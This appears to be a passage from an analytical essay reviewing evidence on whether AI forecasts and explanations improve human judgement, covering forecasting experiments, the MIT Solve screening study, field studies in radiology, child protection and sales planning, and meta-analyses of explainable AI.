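Metaculus gives its own AI forecasters fixed instructions. Before stating a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen. Readers therefore always get a case on each side. Because the model writes this text first, the text is more likely to influence the probability than a justification written afterwards, although this isn't guaranteed. Metaculus designed the instructions to produce good forecasts, and its tournament scores measure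 the forecasts' accuracy, but not whether reading the text helps people judge them.

Companies may also value explanations because they can help get forecasts accepted. Hindustan Times describes the ability to explain a forecast as useful for persuading decision-makers to take it seriously. A company could achieve this without helping its customers recognise the forecasts they should doubt.

### People with a forecasting assistant

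*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a conversation with a language model helps people forecast. In November 2023, 991 online participants answered six questions about the end of that year. Each answer was a quantity, such as the number of commercial flights on 31 December, and participants could type any number.

All participants had a chat window with an AI assistant. One group's assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster by starting from base rates (how often similar things have happened), weighing the evidence on both sides and stating the uncertainty. A second group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts. Participants had to send at least one message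 and could then use the assistant as much or as little as they wanted.

The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth, limited the influence of extreme answers, and divided the errors by their spread in the control group so that they could average across questions. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. The reductions are

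(0.89 − 0.68) / 0.89 ≈ 24%

(0.89 − 0.64) / 0.89 ≈ 28%

Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two assistants was not. It is odd that bad advice helped as much as good advice. When the researchers gave each assistant only the questions, the superforecasting version's answers were closer to the truth on all six.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own answer | Overconfident assistant's own answer | Control group's error | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with overconfident assistant |
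|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin's computing power | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers published | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
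| Dollar–rouble rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bitcoin question explains much of the puzzle. Participants had to estimate the network's total computing power in a unit that makes the right answer enormous, and many seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The typical answer was about 100,000 times higher in the group with the overconfident assistant than in the group with the superforecasting assistant, which made it much closer to the right answer. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference between them was significant. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question only after seeing the results, and they call for a new experiment to test the pattern.

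Even without the bitcoin question, people did not simply copy the answers in the table. On the flights question, the overconfident assistant's answer was 46% too high, yet its users were the most accurate group. They may have got a different figure in conversation, since the model's answers vary between attempts. They may also have used the assistant mostly to learn roughly how many flights there are. Almost any informed figure, even a biased one, will help someone who has no idea whether there are ten thousand or a million flights a day.

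The crowd's results support this second account. A few wild guesses affect the median much less than the average error. When Schoenegger and colleagues used the median forecast for each question, again without bitcoin, the error was 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant. Bad advice thus seems to have prevented wild guesses but moved the other forecasts in the same wrong direction. This matters for an organisation that averages its employees' forecasts, because errors that everyone shares don't cancel out. With the bitcoin question included, however, the overconfident group had the best median, so this evidence of harm also depends on leaving that question out.

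Better forecasters gained about as much as the others. But the researchers measured skill roughly, with only three short questions about future events and participants' guesses at other people's answers.

### The number or the reasons

The experiment can't show whether explanations helped. The control group's model differed from the other two groups' in at least three ways: it was weaker, gave no forecasts, and was less able to reason about quantities. Any of these differences could have produced the gain. Comparing the two assistants doesn't answer the question either, because their instructions changed both the numbers and the arguments they gave. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. This is possible, but people who saw only the model's forecasts might have improved just as much.

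The study also had no group without AI. The researchers gave the control group a weak model so that everyone would spend time with a chatbot, and they acknowledge that their data can't rule out that assistants make people forecast worse than they would on their own. They didn't score the assistants' own answers on the same scale as the participants' errors, so the results don't show whether people with an assistant beat the assistant alone.

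To separate the effects, researchers could use one model and vary only what people see.

| | No reasons | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **No number** | Question only | The model's analysis, with its forecast removed |
| **Number** | The forecast alone | The forecast and the analysis |

The difference between the two groups in the bottom row would show the effect of adding reasons to a numerical forecast. If the researchers also included some forecasts they had deliberately made worse, they could see whether reasons help people reject those in particular. Individual scores in the 2023 experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so if reasons improved scores by 0.05, about a quarter of the total gain, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

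Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published probabilities and reasons from three AI companies in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It also gave experts' median forecasts for six events. Researchers could use this material in an experiment, showing the AI forecasts to some of the experts with reasons and to others without, then comparing the accuracy of their revised forecasts.

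### Combining forecasts by rule

Organisations can also skip the explanation and combine human and AI forecasts by a fixed rule. Designers can use the accuracy of these combined forecasts as a benchmark for explanations. If people who read an AI's reasons forecast less accurately than a simple rule that combines their first estimates with the AI's forecast, the reasons are not worth showing.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied one such rule for yes-or-no questions. A person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Nobody has to judge whether the machine's argument is convincing. Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *m* the chance that the machine is. If their errors are independent,

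accuracy of the rule = *h*² + 2*hm*(1 − *h*)

accuracy of a majority of three people = *h*² + 2*h*²(1 − *h*)

The formulas differ only in that *m* replaces one *h*, so the rule beats the human majority whenever the machine is better than a single person. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 75%, the rule is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority of three people and 75% for the machine alone, so it achieves complementary performance. It also needs an average of 1.4 people per question, compared with about 2.4 for the human majority vote, where the third person votes only when the first two disagree. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time, so adding people makes the answers worse.

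Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, two of which were about world events. One came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a programme run by an American intelligence research agency to compare people, statistical models and combinations of the two. The other came from ForecastBench.

| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
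| People | 111 | 500 |
| Machine | Statistical time-series model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024 |
| Rule's advantage over three people | 10.4 points | 4.5 points |

In both cases, and in the other four sets, the machine alone did even better. People's errors overlapped with the machine's, and the machine was so much more accurate that their corrections did not help. The participants were online volunteers and paid workers, not expert forecasters. Combining forecasts should help more with Pros and the best AI systems of 2026, because they are nearly equal in accuracy. Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins. This suggests that the two sides make their large errors on different questions.

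The rule is less suitable for probabilities. Berger and colleagues converted every human forecast above 50% to "yes" and every one below 50% to "no". The analyst's first estimate of 40% and the AI's 10% would both become "no", so they would count as agreement and no other person would be consulted. Averaging the two estimates would give 25%. The competition also tested a system that combined human and machine probabilities directly, and Schoenegger and colleagues report that it outperformed forecasts by people alone.

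Combining AI systems also has limits. The best system in the Metaculus tournament scored −4.51 against the Pros on its own, while teams of two to ten of the leading systems scored around −2. Larger teams scored lower because the added systems were weaker. Metaculus warns that the differences among the small teams are mostly noise.

An averaging rule uses the analyst's 40% forecast without accounting separately for her knowledge of an unannounced product, and it can't show her that the AI used an old test score. Explanations might help her find such cases, and they would be worth adding if they did so without leading her to change the average in other cases.

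### Forecasts of AI progress

The case for trusting AI forecasters is weaker when the subject is AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* argues that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. It cites a forecast from summer 2026 that gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year.

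Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability show the same tendency. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters at Metaculus gave a 15% chance of an AI system winning the summer Metaculus Cup. An AI system won it two months later. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a survey published in February found that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the human scores on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months after the survey was published, the Forecasting Research Institute said AI systems had probably reached parity, which is short of beating the human scores. Some of the superforecasters had said in advance that an early AI win would be due in large part to the design of the test.

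These misses are weaker evidence than they look. If the 5% and 15% forecasts had both been right and the events independent, the chance of both happening would have been under 1%, but critics choose examples because they went wrong, and a single burst of progress can cause many misses at once. Some experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted therefore regard 2022 to 2026 as one large, correlated error that need not continue. Others think that forecasters' usual method fails on AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for the present case, but people who reasoned from a general theory, such as that more computing power reliably produces better models, may have done better on AI.

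This disagreement matters for explanations because the usual method also produces the rationale that is easiest to check. A reader can look up how often similar events have happened, but she can confirm much less of a theory about what computing power will achieve. If the second group is right, the explanation that is easier to check has tended to accompany the worse forecast, and a reader could have confirmed every figure in that explanation and still been misled.

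She can't easily test the forecast by changing its assumptions either. Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute what happens when a user tells an AI forecaster to assume fast progress. They said the forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies. This is their experience rather than a published test. If it holds for current systems, a user who asks "what if the doubling time is four months?" may get a fluent explanation for a number that the system has simply raised.

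Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence on how people respond to forecasts of AI capability, because its one question on AI was about the number of papers, which measures how active AI researchers are rather than what their systems can do. To find out, researchers would need to give people capability forecasts with and without reasons. Questions that resolve within a few months, such as what the best score on a given test will be, would make this practical.

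Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put much of its money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that these systems were not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he was rejecting them "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

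His reason is reasonable, given the record on AI progress. But that record concerns the speed of technology, while a treaty depends on governments, which superforecasters have more experience predicting. He also had a motive to find an exception. He had accepted the 7% for colds, another unusual question with a 2040 deadline, without a similar objection. An explanation could have helped if it had shown which step made the treaty so unlikely, because he could then have considered whether he had information about that step that the systems lacked.

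### Learning whom to trust

People learn when to trust a weather forecast by seeing the weather the next day. They can't check forecasts of AI risk or of events in 2040 that quickly, and the usual substitutes for feedback all have weaknesses.

One substitute is the system's record on shorter-term questions. But skill at forecasting four months ahead may not carry over to fifteen years, because small influences have time to accumulate and conditions can change entirely. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts made years ahead, but the newspaper notes that capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

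The record may also describe a system that no longer exists. In an earlier example of modest size, the analyst needed about 130 independent outcomes to see whether following the AI had improved her forecasts, which would take 13 months if ten of her questions resolved each month. In less time than that, the Metaculus AI team went from far behind the Pros to almost level with them. Someone who had carefully learned in 2025 to discount AI forecasts would have been discounting them too heavily by spring 2026.

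In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term dangers, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups were equally accurate, so the results don't help readers decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. The scores also don't show whether the arguments participants exchanged made anyone's forecasts more accurate.

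Conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if a government passes a certain law, are also harder to test, because they can be scored only when the condition is met. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, the analyst needs about 650 forecasts to be able to score about 130. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Their record on ordinary questions would therefore have overstated their skill on the questions that matter most for policy.

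Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not answer the user's question. Accidents might be more common after a law passes because the risk was already rising, and a series of near misses led to the law. To find out what the law itself changed, the user would have to see the same country without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, so they can observe the effect that an AI system was asked to predict. However, accurate predictions in Freeciv don't show that the system can also predict the effects of real laws.

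Until outcomes are known, people have to judge distant forecasts by their reasons, by whether other forecasters agree, or by how well the answer fits what they already believe. Alexander judged the common cold forecast by whether other forecasters agreed and the treaty forecast by its fit with prior beliefs. Explanations have the most influence here because users have little else to go on, and users also have the least chance of discovering that an explanation misled them. A designer could restore some feedback by having the system attach short-term predictions to its reasons. For the forecast about colds, it might predict whether a particular nasal spray will start large trials by 2028. If the trials start on time, the reader learns something about that step in the argument, although the forecast for 2040 may still be wrong.

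## Evidence from organisations that use algorithmic advice

People who use forecasts at work often have information that readers of forecasts about distant events lack. A sales planner sees last month's figures, a radiologist has read thousands of scans, and a child-protection worker has just spoken to the caller. They also have superiors to satisfy and a queue of cases. Field studies show how people use advice under these conditions, which most laboratory experiments leave out. But organisations seldom randomly assign who receives advice or an explanation, and often nobody finds out which decisions were right.

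### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

One field experiment, covered in the press in September 2026, assigned explanations at random. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported that written explanations made people follow an AI's recommendations more often without improving their decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research paper, describes the experiment in detail.

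Lane and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for start-ups with social aims. Its screeners read every application first and reject about half, so outside judges can concentrate on the rest. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 applications to a 2024 health competition and had the language model GPT-4 assess them on MIT Solve's five criteria. It recommended passing 20. Of the study's 228 participants, 72 were staff, reviewers or others with ties to MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates, although Wright describes all 228 as experienced.

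Each participant screened applications under two of three conditions: without AI, with the AI's recommendations alone, or with recommendations and a rationale of about 200 words for each criterion. The table shows how often their 3,002 decisions matched the AI's recommendation. Screeners without AI did not see the recommendation, so their figures show how often screeners agree with the AI without its influence.

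| AI's recommendation | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The reasons clearly increased agreement only when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective criteria. These were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth a judge's time. Screeners overrode 56% of rejections on these criteria when they saw only the recommendation, and 44.5% when they also saw the reasons. Screeners could check objective criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, in the application. The reasons therefore had the most influence where they were hardest to check. However, screeners already followed 82% of objective rejections without seeing reasons, so there was less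 room for an increase.

The gap of 11.5 percentage points stayed the same when Lane and colleagues allowed for differences between individual screeners, but it is based on only 17 applications. Experience did little to reduce the effect of adding reasons. With reasons, people with ties to MIT Solve followed subjective rejections about 14 points more often, and the students and graduates did so about 11 points more often.

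This could weaken one of MIT Solve's safeguards. Normally, two people screen each application separately and discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose that all the applications the AI rejected on subjective criteria were alike, and that the two screeners decided independently. They would both reject

without AI: 0.237² ≈ 6%

with the AI's reasons: 0.555² ≈ 31%

of these applications, which would then drop out of the competition without any discussion.

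### Whether the selections were better

Following more rejections does harm only if enough of them are wrong. The researchers use the term "productive override" for correctly departing from a mistaken recommendation.

Lane and colleagues measured quality by having MIT Solve judges rate the applications separately. The next table combines the study's published estimates to show how many points higher the judges rated the proposals that screeners passed than the ones screeners rejected.

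| Quality | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Screeners with either form of AI help were better at separating strong proposals from weak ones. Lane and colleagues state that recommendations alone led to better selections than recommendations with reasons. But the differences between the two forms are small, one difference favours reasons, and none is much larger than the estimates' standard errors of about 0.05. A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), claims more cautiously that both forms of help were better than working without AI and that reasons brought no further improvement.

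The newest version, as Wright describes it, is more critical. It reports that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who saw reasons rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. The panel had four members, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone. The number of participants and their rates of agreement with the AI match those in the earlier version, so the more critical findings probably come from a different way of measuring quality.

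An expert panel is a fair standard for judging whether screeners chose what experts would have chosen, but a weaker guide to which start-ups would have improved people's health. Experts can all overlook the same things, and a rejected start-up doesn't get the prize money that might have helped it prove them wrong. Because the panel has four members, one changed vote can also turn a majority into a tie.

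The number of good proposals that screeners wrongly reject also depends on how strict the AI is. Lane and colleagues set the AI to reject any proposal it gave less than a 75% chance of meeting a criterion, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. As a result, the AI passed 42% of proposals, while screeners without AI passed 68%. With a more lenient AI, screeners who followed its advice would have rejected fewer good proposals but passed more bad ones.

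### Whether reasons replaced checking

Wright quotes the newest version's claim that the explanations worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The earlier version contains some evidence for this. Screeners took about as long to decide with the AI's reasons as without AI, and the average difference of two seconds was well within the margin of error. They had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each application, and at 240 words a minute, reading one 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds, a third of that time. Screeners who read the rationale therefore probably spent less time on the application itself. But the time limit may be partly responsible, and someone with half an hour for each proposal might read both carefully.

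The researchers also recorded mouse clicks, which are harder to interpret. Lane and colleagues report that when screeners saw reasons for an objective rejection, those who clicked more were more likely to override it, and they take this as a sign of closer scrutiny. Their own estimates don't support this. Among screeners without AI, more clicking went with fewer passes, with a coefficient of −0.394. For screeners who saw reasons, the model adds 0.285:

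−0.394 + 0.285 = −0.109

Among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked more were, if anything, more likely to reject the proposal, though this link was weaker than among screeners without AI. A screener who already disagrees with the AI may also click around to find support for her own view rather than to check the AI's advice.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to measure participants' attention as they used a prototype that gave advice on nurses' shift plans. When the prototype explained its advice, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. But they did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel significantly more confident. An explanation may therefore draw attention away from the evidence even when it doesn't persuade people.

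### Radiologists who questioned the AI

Radiologists can compare an AI's output with the scan. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied three departments of a large American hospital. Two used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer respectively, and the third used one to estimate bone age, a measure of how far a child's skeleton has developed. The tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without explanations, which made the radiologists less certain.

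The lung-cancer radiologists consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call AI interrogation practices, in which experts relate the AI's claims to their own. For example, if the tool marks a spot that a radiologist passed over in her own reading of a scan, she can look at the image again, work out what the tool may have responded to, and decide whether it changes her diagnosis. Radiologists in the other two departments did not use these practices or incorporate the AI's results into their decisions.

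Questioning the AI adds to the time a radiologist spends on each scan. If it added one minute per scan, a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would need another hour. A hospital that buys an AI tool to save time may therefore discourage radiologists from questioning it, even though their questioning makes the tool useful.

The three departments used different tools for different tasks, so their working habits may not fully explain the contrast. Lebovitz and colleagues studied how radiologists formed their judgements, not whether the extra effort made diagnoses more accurate. But the lung-cancer department shows that people can question unexplained advice if they have evidence of their own. With an explanation, these radiologists might have saved time because they would have known what the tool had responded to. They might also have been tempted to skip the second look at the scan.

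### Wrong risk scores in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-protection workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A statistical model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the people involved. A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so some calls received a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

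Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The score was only a number and gave no sign of the error. But the workers knew what the caller had said, which the model did not use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. A low score might therefore look odd to a worker who had just heard about a serious injury.

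This result is more encouraging than those of laboratory studies of automation bias, in which explanations did not reduce errors. One likely reason is that the workers had some information that did not come through the faulty system. If the fault had erased a family's earlier reports, a language model given the faulty data could have written a convincing case for low risk, entirely consistent with the score. A trace that listed "earlier reports: 0" would have been more useful, but only to a worker who knew about the reports or looked them up.

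De-Arteaga and colleagues did not choose which calls received wrong scores, so those calls may have differed from others in ways that also affected the decisions. A worker who rejected a miscalculated score may still have made the wrong decision about the child, and the county may never learn what happened in a family it did not investigate.

### When sales planners improve a forecast

Companies that keep both the formula's original sales forecast and the planner's adjusted version can compare each with what they later sold. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to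 help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

Fildes and Goodwin's 2021 case study of a British pharmaceutical company found a similar pattern. According to Feddersen's summary, large downward adjustments improved the forecasts, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse on average.

The size of an adjustment probably matters because it reflects the planner's reason for making it. A planner who learns that a major customer has cancelled an order will make a large change, while one who just has a feeling that the forecast is low will make a small one. Suppose the formula forecasts 100 units and the company sells 120. Any increase of less than 40 units brings the forecast closer, and any reduction makes it worse. A planner who reacts to random movements will choose the right direction only about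 half the time, so her small gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancel out, and any overshooting makes her forecasts worse overall.

Telling planners to make bigger adjustments would therefore be a mistake. When the program blocked small adjustments, the students in Goodwin and colleagues' study made bigger ones, mostly without success.

Other field studies that Feddersen reviews also suggest that forecasters benefit from information the formula lacks. Edmundson and colleagues compared forecasters who knew the product with others who knew only the industry, and found that only product knowledge made forecasts significantly more accurate. Sanders and Ritzman found that experienced warehouse planners did about as well as a statistical method when sales were steady, but better when sales varied a lot. In a British healthcare company, Mathews and Diamantopoulos found that managers were good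 at picking out inaccurate statistical forecasts to revise, although they too were optimistic.

Blattberg and Hoch studied five companies in which managers and statistical models forecast about equally well. On average, the managers' forecasts accounted for 25% of the variation that the models left unexplained. If a model explained 60% of the variation in sales, for example, the managers' forecasts could account for another 10 percentage points. Combining their forecasts with the models' improved accuracy.

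Sales figures are also an imperfect benchmark. If a planner lowers a forecast and the company then makes too little of the product, shops may run out. This lowers sales and makes the adjustment look more accurate than it was.

Planners also change forecasts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Feddersen describes adjustments as a way for managers to show that they have reviewed a forecast, or to appear competent when nobody tracks whether the changes helped. At the pharmaceutical company, planners made some adjustments to please colleagues who wanted models that looked smooth and fitted past sales closely. Departments may also prefer forecasts that err in different directions. A sales team might prefer a low forecast that it can easily beat, while a warehouse might prefer a high one to avoid running out of stock.

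A better explanation of the formula won't prevent adjustments like these, because the planner may already understand and believe the forecast. Requiring planners to record a reason for each change reduced unnecessary adjustments in Goodwin's experiments, and it could do more in a company that later compares those reasons with sales. If changes marked "cancelled order" usually improve the forecast and those marked "looks too low" usually don't, planners can learn which of their reasons to trust. This only works if they record their real reasons, and they may be reluctant to admit that they changed a forecast to please the sales director.

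## What the meta-analyses find

Many of the experiments on explanations were too small to be conclusive, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average. Because studies score people in different ways, researchers first convert each result into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In a 2020 experiment on the fat content of meals, for example, people who saw an AI's predictions were right 68% of the time, and people who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. The standard deviation was about 12 points, so

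effect size = (74 − 68) / 12 = 0.5

Heterogeneity is the variation between studies' results beyond what chance would produce. Researchers often report it as *I*², the percentage of the total variation that chance doesn't explain. When *I*² is high, the average result may be a poor guide to any particular study's result.

### Three baselines

Meta-analyses of AI advice can seem to contradict each other because they use different baselines. Suppose that people are right 60% of the time working alone, 71% when they see an AI's predictions without explanations, and 72% when they see the predictions with explanations. Suppose also that the AI alone is right 75% of the time and that the standard deviation is 15 points.

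| Baseline | Accuracy | Difference from 72% | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 60% | +12 points | 0.80 |
| Person with the prediction alone | 71% | +1 point | 0.07 |
| Better of person and AI | 75% | −3 points | −0.20 |

The same 72% is a large improvement over people working alone, almost no improvement over people using the AI without an explanation, and worse than the AI alone. A hospital that must leave decisions to its doctors may care most about the first comparison. An organisation that could let the AI decide alone needs the third, which is the test of complementary performance. The second matters most to a designer deciding whether to add an explanation, because it is the only one that isolates the explanation's effect.

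### The pooled results

Three meta-analyses cover these baselines. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, started with 393 articles and found nine with suitable data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

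| Baseline | Meta-analysis | Pooled effect | 95% interval | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | 85% |
| Person without AI | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 94% |
| Person without AI | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Prediction alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | 57% |
| Prediction alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |
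| Better of person and AI | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 98% |

The results follow the same pattern as the invented example. AI help makes people considerably more accurate, but showing them an explanation along with the prediction adds very little further accuracy. On average, people with AI help do worse than either the person or the AI would alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro and colleagues included AI help both with and without explanations, so their figures describe AI help in general.

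### What explanations add to a prediction

Schemmer and colleagues and Haag arrived at almost the same estimate of the additional effect of explanations, 0.07 and 0.09 respectively, but Schemmer and colleagues concluded that there was no effect, while Haag found a small benefit. Haag's estimate is statistically significant because it comes from 7,706 participants, compared with 999 in the earlier analysis. The two analyses share several articles, so their results are only partly independent. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 to 15 points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about one percentage point.

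Even this average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers had not explained how they assigned people to groups or had excluded many participants afterwards. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the four high-risk studies, out of 33, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

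The type of explanation made no clear difference. Explanations of which features drove the prediction had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals both ran from below −0.1 to above 0.2, so the analysis could have missed real differences. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. A counterfactual might help people explore how a model behaves but only slow them down when they have to classify cases quickly.

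The meta-analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, whereas Haag put predictions with confidence scores in the group without explanations. A study in which such scores helped people would therefore make explanations look better in the first analysis and worse in the second.

The effects also vary widely between studies. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, that is a loss of 7 points to a gain of 9. Some of this spread may come from poor data. The largest gain, 1.36, came from a group of 15 people in an experiment on insulin doses. Schemmer and colleagues describe that experiment as finding no significant difference. They had to read many standard deviations off published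 charts, which could explain the mismatch.

### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues found that the relative skill of the person and the AI mattered most. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks below.

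| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, many readers of AI forecasts would struggle to judge when to trust the system, like the people judging hotel reviews, because it forecasts better than they do.

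The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between set options (−0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (0.19, not significantly different from zero). Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to give them less attention. That suggestion goes further than the evidence, because the analysis grouped all explanations together, whether or not people could check them. They also acknowledge having too few studies to detect whether explanations work only under certain conditions, such as with a particular type of AI.

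A later analysis of the same 74 articles, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), found one such combination. It recorded whether participants learned the correct answer as they went along. The August 2026 version reports these effects for people who saw explanations, compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

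| Participants learned the correct answers | Effect sizes | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, feedback made little difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how reliable the AI is. If so, explanations would help the analyst less, because she has to wait a year for each outcome. The −0.31 compares people who saw explanations with the better of person and AI, not with people who saw only the prediction, so it doesn't show that explanations would harm her.

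The evidence for this conclusion is thin. No study in the analysis randomly assigned feedback, and only four articles included both feedback and explanations. In one of the four, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not increase the gain, and the people and the AI were evenly matched, which made it easier for them to do better together than either did alone. When Berger and colleagues checked, one at a time, whether other differences between the studies could account for the pattern, its direction did not change. But four articles are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of whatever else they have in common.

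### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most participants in the experiments Berger and colleagues coded also had little chance to learn. All 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments, and 332 came from a single session. Participants typically completed 30 trials. For 272 results, they never found out during the main task whether they had been right. Haag excluded studies that gave explanations only after a task to help people with the next one. Studies in this literature have therefore hardly tested the theory that people gradually learn from explanations.

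Few of the participants resembled professional users. Schemmer and colleagues found only online studies, which recruited participants through platforms such as Mechanical Turk. The studies collected by Vaccaro and colleagues included some doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference. But even doctors have little time to learn a new system in a short experiment.

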